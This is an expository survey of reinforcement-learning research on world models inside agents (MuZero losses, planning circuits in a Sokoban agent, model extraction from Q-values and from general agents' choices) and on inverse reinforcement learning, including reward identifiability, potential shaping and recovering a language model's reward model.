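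### Whether reward and value are enough

Later systems often add a loss that trains g to predict the encoding of the next observation:

extra loss = ‖ g(h(o), a) − h(o′) ‖²

Here o′ is the observation that follows o after action a, and g stands for only the next internal state it outputs. This loss pulls the imagined states towards the encodings of real observations. A network could reduce the loss to zero by encoding every observation identically, so researchers usually hold the target h(o′) fixed while they adjust the prediction.

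Research so far suggests that extra losses based on observations are unnecessary on some tasks but important on harder ones, especially when rewards are rare. Even when every reward in a stretch of play is 0, the next observation contains information. De Vries and colleagues found that the extra loss sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are sparse, but not in cart-pole, where they are frequent. Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations, which made it slightly more accurate but did not change the overall pattern of their results.

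Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) studied the question on simulated humanoids and dogs in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. One method in their study trains the model to predict values but trains the value function separately. This method was stable without the extra loss but needed it to make real progress on the humanoid tasks.

Voelcker and colleagues also found a flaw in MuZero's loss when the model is random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A correct random model draws its outcome independently, so its outcome differs from the real one half the time, and its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, so training with this loss favors a model without randomness. They correct this by subtracting an estimate of the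 variance in the model's predictions. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model without randomness can correctly predict the average value one step ahead, which supports MuZero's original design. Random models still did better on the dog tasks.

The best recent evidence for value prediction alone comes from *VPFlow* (2026), which trains agents to reach goals using recorded data. It compares a model trained to predict values with one trained to predict the next internal state. The value-trained model had much larger errors in its internal states but smaller errors in value, and it still reached its goals. *VPFlow* concludes that errors in the internal states are a poor guide to how well an agent will plan. But the comparison used only successful episodes, so it shows that agents can succeed without accurate internal states, but not how often each model fails.

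Two other systems keep the extra loss. *FlowMPC* (2026), which improves robot policies in tasks with yes-or-no rewards, uses it in the version that plans with internal states. *HaM-World* (2026) trains its model on both single steps and longer imagined sequences, because small one-step errors can accumulate during planning.

In *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, Acharjee and Ravindran (2026) keep the training losses of a model-based system but remove the planning. Their agent performed well across 80 environments, including robot control and Atari games, using the same settings in each. They conclude that representations aligned with value can provide much of the benefit usually credited to planning. But their networks were also trained to predict the next internal state and whether the episode would end, so the representations did not come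 from reward and value alone.

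## World models found inside agents built without one

Model-free agents have no component like MuZero's for predicting what happens next, and training doesn't penalize them for wrong guesses about the next state. Researchers have still found working parts of a world model inside one such agent, and have shown that the values or choices of other model-free agents contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

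### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. A player who doesn't look ahead will often make this kind of mistake.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a model-free agent on 250 million steps of Sokoban, with four boxes on an 8×8 board. The agent sees the whole board, so it has no hidden state to infer. Its designers did not build in any way to work out where a series of moves would lead.

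The agent's network is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out as a grid. Here, each of the board's 64 squares has 32 numbers in each of three layers, and a square's numbers change mainly in response to those at the same square and its neighbours. The network updates all three layers three times before every move. These repeated updates allow it to compute a plan, although the design doesn't require it to.

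DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban and solve more levels when they have extra time before moving. Both facts suggest planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behavior, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

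They trained linear probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. Because both facts concern the future, the researchers could label a square only after seeing the rest of the episode.

Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer kept for a single square. Because most squares have the label "never", the score gave all five labels equal weight. The probes did far better than similar probes that used the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the raw-board probes a lot but helped the probes of the network's activity very little. The network therefore seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

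Taken together, the labels for a whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples the researchers examined, several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. The board didn't change during this time, but the network went through 15 more rounds of updates, and the plan decoded with the probes came to match the agent's later moves more closely. This is better evidence of a search than the selected examples, because it is an average over all 1,000 episodes.

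### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues changed these plans to test whether the agent used them. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each label. Adding the weights for "never" to a square's 32 numbers makes the network's activity there look more like "never".

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. The routes were for the agent's own walk to the boxes in one set of levels, and for pushing a box to its target in the other. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with weights from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

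| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random probes, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. The agent completed the level by a different route, so the intervention changed more than its next move. However, the researchers added "never" to the short route at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a single change to the plan would last.

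Plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to think. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The more accurately the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given that extra time.

Similar evidence came from a small version of Pac-Man and from a Sokoban agent with a different type of network. It is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits a DRC because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and each move changes only a few neighbouring squares.

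### The circuit that builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how another DRC agent constructs its plans. They didn't need probes, because many of the 96 channels in the network's memory have a plain meaning. Each channel holds one number per square. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right.

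An inspection of all the agent's channels identified 59 "path channels" that hold the plan. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing this to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

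Intervening on the path channels also worked better than intervening with a probe. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended next move in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Once the channels had meanings, the researchers could read much of the planning algorithm from the weights that connect them:

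1. Weights from the picture of the board place short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time. Activity in a "right" channel spreads one square to the right from a box, or one square back to the left from a target. Weaker weights allow turns, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same extension weights pass this back along the path, which removes the dead end and lets another route take over.
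4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

The extension weights encode one fact about the game, that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative activity at walls encodes another. Taufeeque and colleagues call these "some components of a transition model". Their account doesn't include anything that predicts the whole next board the way MuZero's dynamics function predicts a whole internal state. Still, these components are enough for finding a path. When the researchers multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

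The network's way of comparing paths differs from the reward it was trained on. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, but activity along a path doesn't weaken as the path gets longer. The agent prefers short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They consider the mismatch harmless here. They found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

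### Working backwards from Q-values

The Sokoban researchers had to guess which facts the network might represent. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) instead start with an agent's Q-values and calculate which environment would make them consistent, without looking at a network's activity.

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose the agent has learned Q-values for several goals, and each goal g has its own reward r(s′, g) for arriving in a state. The Bellman equation is then

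Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

where the sum is over all possible next states. The expression in brackets is what arriving in s′ is worth under goal g. Letcher and colleagues call it M(g, s′). Anyone who has the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions can calculate it, because V(s′, g) is the Q-value of whatever the agent would do in s′. That leaves P as the only unknown.

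For each state and action, there is one equation per goal and one unknown probability per possible next state. Together, these equations form a linear system:

M · P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the Bellman equation balances, whereas Q-learning adjusts the Q-values to fit a fixed environment. P-learning needs no further experience of the real environment.

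Whether the system has a single solution depends on the goals. If several models fit, they are value equivalent for this agent, and P-learning's result depends partly on its initial guess.

### Three rooms and two goals

In a simple example, an agent can get from any of three rooms, A, B and C, to any other in one move. From A, a door leads to C and a corridor leads to B. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal room, which ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A researcher has the agent's Q-values but doesn't know where the corridor goes.

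When the goal is C, arriving in C is worth 1. Arriving in A or B is worth 0.9, because the agent can enter C on its next move. The agent's Q-value for taking the corridor from A is 0.9, so the corridor could lead either to B or back to A. Further training on this goal wouldn't show which, because the Q-value is already correct and would be the same in either case.

Now suppose the agent has also learned Q-values for reaching B.

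| Next room | Worth of arriving, goal C | Worth of arriving, goal B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Q-value of the corridor** | **0.9** | **1** |

Only room B matches the corridor's Q-values for both goals, so the corridor must lead to B.

The same method works for random outcomes. Suppose room A also has a trapdoor that drops the agent into one of the three rooms, and the agent's Q-values for taking it are 0.92 for goal C and 0.95 for goal B. Under goal C, landing in C is worth 1 and landing elsewhere is worth 0.9, so the probability of C is (0.92 − 0.9) / 0.1, or 20%. The same calculation gives 50% for B, which leaves 30% for A. Small errors in the Q-values change these estimates a lot. If the Q-value for goal B were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the estimate for B would be 60%.

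A different reward can also break a tie. If entering B carried a penalty of 0.05, arriving there with C as the goal would be worth 0.85 instead of 0.9, and one goal would be enough to identify the corridor. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment without randomness, almost every reward function identifies all the transitions, even with one goal. Exact ties are rare in general but common when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, because states at equal distances from the goal then have equal values.

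The guarantee is harder to get in random environments, where it generally requires at least as many goals as states. Fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

Varying an agent's behaviour doesn't replace varying its rewards. A new goal adds equations that the old goal may never supply, however thoroughly the agent learns it. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct environments that can't be identified using any single reward function, even from the Q-values for every policy and discount factor. Similarly, adding more CoinRun levels of the same kind could not distinguish the coin from the right-hand end.

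### How many goals were enough

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares divided into four rooms. They trained agents on different numbers of goals, extracted a model from each agent's Q-values, and used the model to plan for two tasks the agent had not trained on.

| Version | Effect of a move | Goals used | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The agent goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
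| Windy | Half the time the agent goes in the chosen direction, otherwise to one side of it | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

Two of these results depended on extra help. In the deterministic version, the researchers subtracted a random amount from the reward for each square, which removed the ties. In the windy version, they built into the extraction method the fact that a move always ends on the same square or a neighbouring one. This reduced the unknown probabilities for each move from 68 to five, and since probabilities add up to 1, four goals can be enough to determine them. The teleporting version had neither, and its 20 goals were still far fewer than the 68 in the general guarantee, possibly because nearly all of its moves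 have only one outcome.

In Reacher, an agent controls an arm with two joints. The researchers trained it on four goals, each a target position for the fingertip. The agent's Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. The size of this error is hard to interpret because the extraction method starts by assuming that a step changes almost nothing, which may already be nearly right when steps are short.

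The planning results are more convincing. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new tasks in the real environment. One task was to make the joints turn at given speeds, although no reward in the original agent's training had depended directly on speed. This probably worked because joint speed affects how soon the fingertip reaches a position, so accurate Q-values for positions have to depend on speed.

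Better agents also had more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes, with ten training runs each, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the accuracy of its extracted model was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. This doesn't show that better models caused the better performance, because larger networks may learn more accurate Q-values, which would improve both.

In MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach positions and another to reach speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But if both models share the same errors, part of the similarity may come from the extraction method, which used the same settings for both.

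P-learning requires an agent that learns Q-values and can fully observe its environment. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Many agents have no Q-values to examine. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices alone, if the agent is competent at a wide range of goals.

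They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, and that transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the true state. It receives a goal as input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and it can include alternatives. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, the agent must succeed at least half as often as an optimal one. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent was trained or what kind of network it uses.

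The proof describes how to measure any transition probability by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability p that pulling a lever turns on a light. The agent gets a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the left button, then pull the lever ten times, with the light coming on at most k times.
- Press the right button, then pull the lever ten times, with the light coming on more than k times.

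The first press commits the agent to one alternative. After that it can only keep returning to the lever and pulling it, so skill no longer affects the result. An optimal agent therefore presses the button for whichever outcome is likelier. If p is 0.3, the chances are:

| k | At most k lights | More than k lights | Optimal first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
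| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The researcher raises k until the agent switches from right to left. Here it switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each probability is at most

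√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pulls of the lever make a goal of depth 21, since each pull counts as two steps and the button as one. With p at 0.3 and δ at 0.5, the error is at most about 0.2. This limit falls slowly as depth increases, and reducing it to 0.02 would take goals of depth 2,000 or so. It is also weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the limit at depth 21 is about 1.4 percentage points, so the agent might be competent without having learned that the event can happen at all.

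Depth also matters because an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the size of any transition probability, as Richens and colleagues prove. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, and the same action can be best under many different probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

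### How much the theorem covers

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random, and it may see only part of the state. For random agents, δ has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons would succeed half the time for every k. That is always at least half the best possible chance, but nobody could learn anything about the lever from the agent's choices. With partial observation, nobody can recover the transitions unless the agent's observations are informative enough.

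Cifuentes also notes that the goals central to the proof test whether an agent knows which of two events is more likely, rather than whether it can move around intelligently. I think this is the most important limit on how widely the theorem applies in practice. An agent might be excellent at finding its way to any room in a building but unable to tell whether a lever will work more than three times in ten. The theorem wouldn't apply to that agent, although most people would call it competent.

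*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues, in a related objection, that general agents are usually close to optimal only at a few critical transitions, such as bottlenecks that many routes pass through. Where an agent isn't competent, a different model of the environment can explain the same policy equally well. An agent's choices may therefore determine only some parts of a world model accurately.

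### Whether the agent uses the model

Even if an agent's choices completely determine a world model, the agent may not use that model to make them. Like the tic-tac-toe program Li and colleagues describe, an agent could look up the correct button for every value of k in a long table, and a researcher could still work out p from its choices.

Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They titled the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models* (2025). In later versions they changed "need" to "contain", which fits the result better because "need" could suggest that the agent has to consult the model.

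Unlike a probe, the theorem's extraction method is the same for every agent and involves no training. Any information it recovers about the environment must therefore have come from the agent's choices, not from the method itself.

The Reacher agent shows the difference between containing a model and using one. Its Q-values held enough information to plan for joint speeds, but it had learned to pursue only four fingertip positions, so researchers had to extract the model and train a new policy inside it. There is weaker evidence that the Sokoban agent has a complete model, but much stronger evidence that it uses what it has, because changing the plan inside its network changed its route.

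This difference matters for a safety application that Richens and colleagues propose, which is to extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether plans are safe. An accurate model would help predict a plan's effects, whether or not the agent uses the model itself. Predicting what the agent will do is harder because that depends on the agent's beliefs, including mistaken ones. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover these beliefs if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to them, but that version of the theorem assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it.

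## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from behaviour

The systems described so far received rewards, and the question was whether they learned the reasons behind them. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees an agent's actions but not its rewards, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. The observer usually knows where each action leads, whereas the P-learning of Letcher and colleagues starts from known rewards and recovers the environment.

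Researchers have used the method to study animals, to train machines on tasks whose reward is hard to write down, and to infer what people want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. A system that only has to copy a driver can use any reward that produces similar driving, but an observer who wants to know the driver's motives needs the driver's actual reward.

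### The original formulation

Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. Ng and Russell gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They first described every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

An agent moves along a chain of three squares, A, B and Goal. In A and B it can go on to the next square or stay, and reaching Goal ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees the agent go straight from A to B to Goal. The rewards for arriving in A, B and Goal are a, b and g, and staying in a square counts as arriving there again.

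Staying in a square forever earns ten times the reward for one arrival, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Going on from B earns g, and going on from A earns b + 0.9g. The observed behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when

g ≥ 10b  and  b + 0.9g ≥ 10a

For larger environments, the condition takes a matrix form:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ and Pₐ contain the transition probabilities for the observed action and the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …, which is the value of each state under the observed behaviour. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

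Many rewards meet it. In the chain, all of these do:

| Reward for A, B, Goal | What the agent would care about |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Reaching Goal |
| −1, −1, 0 | Getting out of A and B |
| 0, 1, 10 | Reaching B, and Goal much more |
| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |

To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, which they could find efficiently by linear programming. If the rewards in the chain must lie between −1 and 1, rewards of −1, −1 and 1 give the largest total margin in favour of going on. This gives the observer a single answer, but the choice comes from the rule rather than the agent's behaviour, since an agent with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 would have behaved the same way.

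### The maximum-entropy version

People don't always take the best action, and sometimes no reward other than zero everywhere makes all their choices optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat behaviour as random but more likely to follow a path with a higher reward:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) counts the path's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ gives each feature a weight. The product θ · f is the path's total reward. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of the exponentials over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

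Many distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations, but this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference that the counts don't require. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward weights until the model's counts match the observed ones. For example, if drivers make two left turns per trip and the model predicts three, the procedure lowers the weight on left turns.

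Partly random behaviour can reveal more about the reward than perfect behaviour. If a driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips and a back road on 20%, the difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, under the formula. If the driver always takes the motorway, the observer learns which route is better but not by how much. This extra information is reliable only if the formula correctly describes how people's choices vary.

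Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. The model learned weights for 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns, and then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
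|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities for each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The method that assigns probabilities to each action can wrongly favour one route over others that are equally good. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. At the first junction, this method divides the probability equally between the two roads, so the separate route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a probability of one third.

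The taxi test checked predictions of where drivers went. It couldn't check the weights themselves, because there was no independent record of how much drivers disliked left turns. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed, because infinitely many rewards could explain an expert's behaviour.

### Potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number obviously leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A less obvious change, potential shaping, can make the rewards look completely different. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

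new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the agent in the chain originally gets a reward of 1 for reaching Goal and 0 for everything else, and the potential is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to Goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

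The discounted total from A is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), or 0.9, as before. From B, going on earns −4, while staying forever earns −0.5 × 10, or −5. Going on is still better by 1, as it was with the original rewards.

An observer who recovered the new rewards might conclude that the agent likes B and fears Goal. Both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour, so watching this agent in this chain for longer could not correct the mistake.

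In general, the added terms cancel. Each step adds γΦ(s′) for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, once discounted, for the state it leaves, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting state. Every plan from a given state therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Designers can use it to give earlier feedback without changing the task, as Allchin did with the hidden automata.

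### How much behaviour leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit an agent that prefers high reward but also has some preference for randomness. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, the possible rewards are

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · expected value of v(s′)

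where λ measures the preference for randomness. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, and each choice gives a reward that produces precisely the observed behaviour. The numbers v(s) turn out to be the values of the states, so an observer who knew those as well could calculate the reward.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The office grid from the reward-machine experiments has 108 squares with four moves in each, so there are 432 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four moves in each square must add up to 1, so watching the agent gives only three independent numbers per square, or 324 in all. That leaves 108 free numbers, one for each square.

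In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) also allow the reward to depend on where an action leads. They prove that, for two standard models of noisy behaviour, the observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping and one further kind of change, which redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, if a jump succeeds half the time, rewards of 1 for landing and 1 for falling have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9, so the agent behaves the same way under both. An agent that always acts optimally reveals even less, because its behaviour stays the same under any change to the reward that keeps the best actions best.

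None of this matters if the observer uses the recovered reward to train a new agent in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit noisy behaviour of these kinds have the same optimal policies there.

### Using the reward somewhere else

A change in the discount factor can make shaped rewards lead to different behaviour from the original rewards. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.9 receives the shaped rewards from the chain, going on from B still earns −4, but staying there forever now earns −0.5 / 0.13, or about −3.8. The agent will therefore stay in B and never reach Goal, whereas with the original rewards it would still go on. With a larger potential at B, an even smaller change in the discount factor would reverse the agent's choice.

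The jump example shows the same thing when the environment changes. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 40%, rewards of 11 for success and −9 for failure average −1, while a reward of 1 for either outcome still averages 1. The agent with the first set of rewards now avoids the jump, while the other still makes it.

Skalse and Abate prove that no method based on the standard models of behaviour can guarantee a good result once the discount factor or any transition probability changes. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Even after a tiny change, some of the rewards that fitted the original behaviour are a distance of 1 apart. The result for discount factors holds in every environment except those where actions make no difference.

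This is a worst case. A learning method biased towards simple rewards might well select 0, 0 and 1 over the shaped version, and that reward would transfer without difficulty. The proof for transition probabilities also relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. But an observer who has seen the agent in only one environment can't tell from its behaviour whether the method selected a reward that transfers.

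The same sensitivity can help an observer who sees the agent in more than one setting. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. In the chain, an observer who saw the agent go on at 0.87 could rule out the shaped rewards.

### When the observer is wrong about the agent

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which

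P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

so that better actions are more likely and a larger β means fewer mistakes. People don't follow this formula exactly, and Skalse and Abate examined which departures from it do damage.

Some of these errors are harmless. If the observer has the wrong β, every recovered reward is too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. More generally, the observer will recover a reward with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally but takes the best ones most often. An observer who assumes perfect behaviour has no such guarantee.

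Even small errors about the discount factor or the environment can be serious. Suppose an agent has the shaped rewards and a discount factor of 0.87, so it stays in B. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer rewards that make staying best at 0.9, but the agent's real rewards make going on best at that factor. This matters in practice because evidence from psychology suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor.

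One response is to learn how people plan at the same time as what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The agent in the chain might have any of these combinations:

| How the agent chooses | Its reward for reaching Goal |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 |
| Always goes on, whatever the reward | Any number |

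Each combination takes the agent from A to B to Goal. Observing the agent in other environments wouldn't distinguish the first two rows, because an agent that takes the worst action under reversed rewards behaves the same everywhere as one that takes the best action under the original rewards.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because turning "best" into "worst" and changing the sign of the reward adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that looks for the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate solutions of this kind available. The observer has to add an assumption that can't be inferred from the behaviour alone, for example that a chess player who loses was trying to win. Such assumptions are often reasonable.

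### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues, applies this reasoning to the person who wrote the reward. A designer usually has certain situations in mind when writing a reward function and may overlook others. The agent receives the function, called the proxy, along with the environment it was written for, and treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted.

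The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β · T)

T is the true reward that an agent would earn, on average, by following the proxy in that environment. Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) · P(true reward)

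The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a proxy reward for maps containing grass, dirt paths and a target, and the agent then had to act on maps that also contained lava. Because the original maps had no lava, the proxy contained no evidence about whether lava was good or bad. An agent that took the proxy literally often crossed the lava. The inverse-reward-design agent mostly avoided it by choosing a route that did well under the worst of several plausible true rewards.

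We can see why the agent needed that caution with a small calculation. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, and a detour takes eight steps. The agent considers rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for the lava equally likely.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
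| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

An agent that maximised the average reward would still cross the lava. Uncertainty about the reward changes this agent's route only because the agent also plans for the worst case. Planning for the worst case would also make it avoid unfamiliar terrain that the designer would have liked.

This agent starts with much more information than the agents in earlier sections. Its inputs include the reward function as a formula and the environment the designer had in mind, and its builders have also given it a model of how designers choose.

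### Recovering a language model's reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from human comparisons. They then adjust the language model to score well while keeping its behaviour fairly close to the original. Outsiders usually can't inspect the reward model, and even its developers may not know which features of an answer earn high scores. Inverse methods offer a way to infer these features from how the language model's behaviour changed.

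Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the fact that this kind of training has a known ideal result:

P_trained(y | x) = P_base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and R is the reward model's score. β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal from 5% to 20% and the probability of a helpful answer from 10% to 20%. The refusal has become four times as likely and the helpful answer twice as likely. The refusal's score must therefore be higher than the helpful answer's by β · ln 2, even though both answers are now equally likely.

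A language model can produce far too many answers for anyone to calculate Z(x), so the researchers train a separate network to give scores. For each prompt, the network sees one answer from the trained model and four from the base model, and it has to identify the trained model's answer:

P(answer i is from the trained model) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₁) + … + exp(R₅))

All five answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) affects them equally and cancels out. Beigi and colleagues used 50,000 pairs of answers and a scoring network with 98 million parameters.

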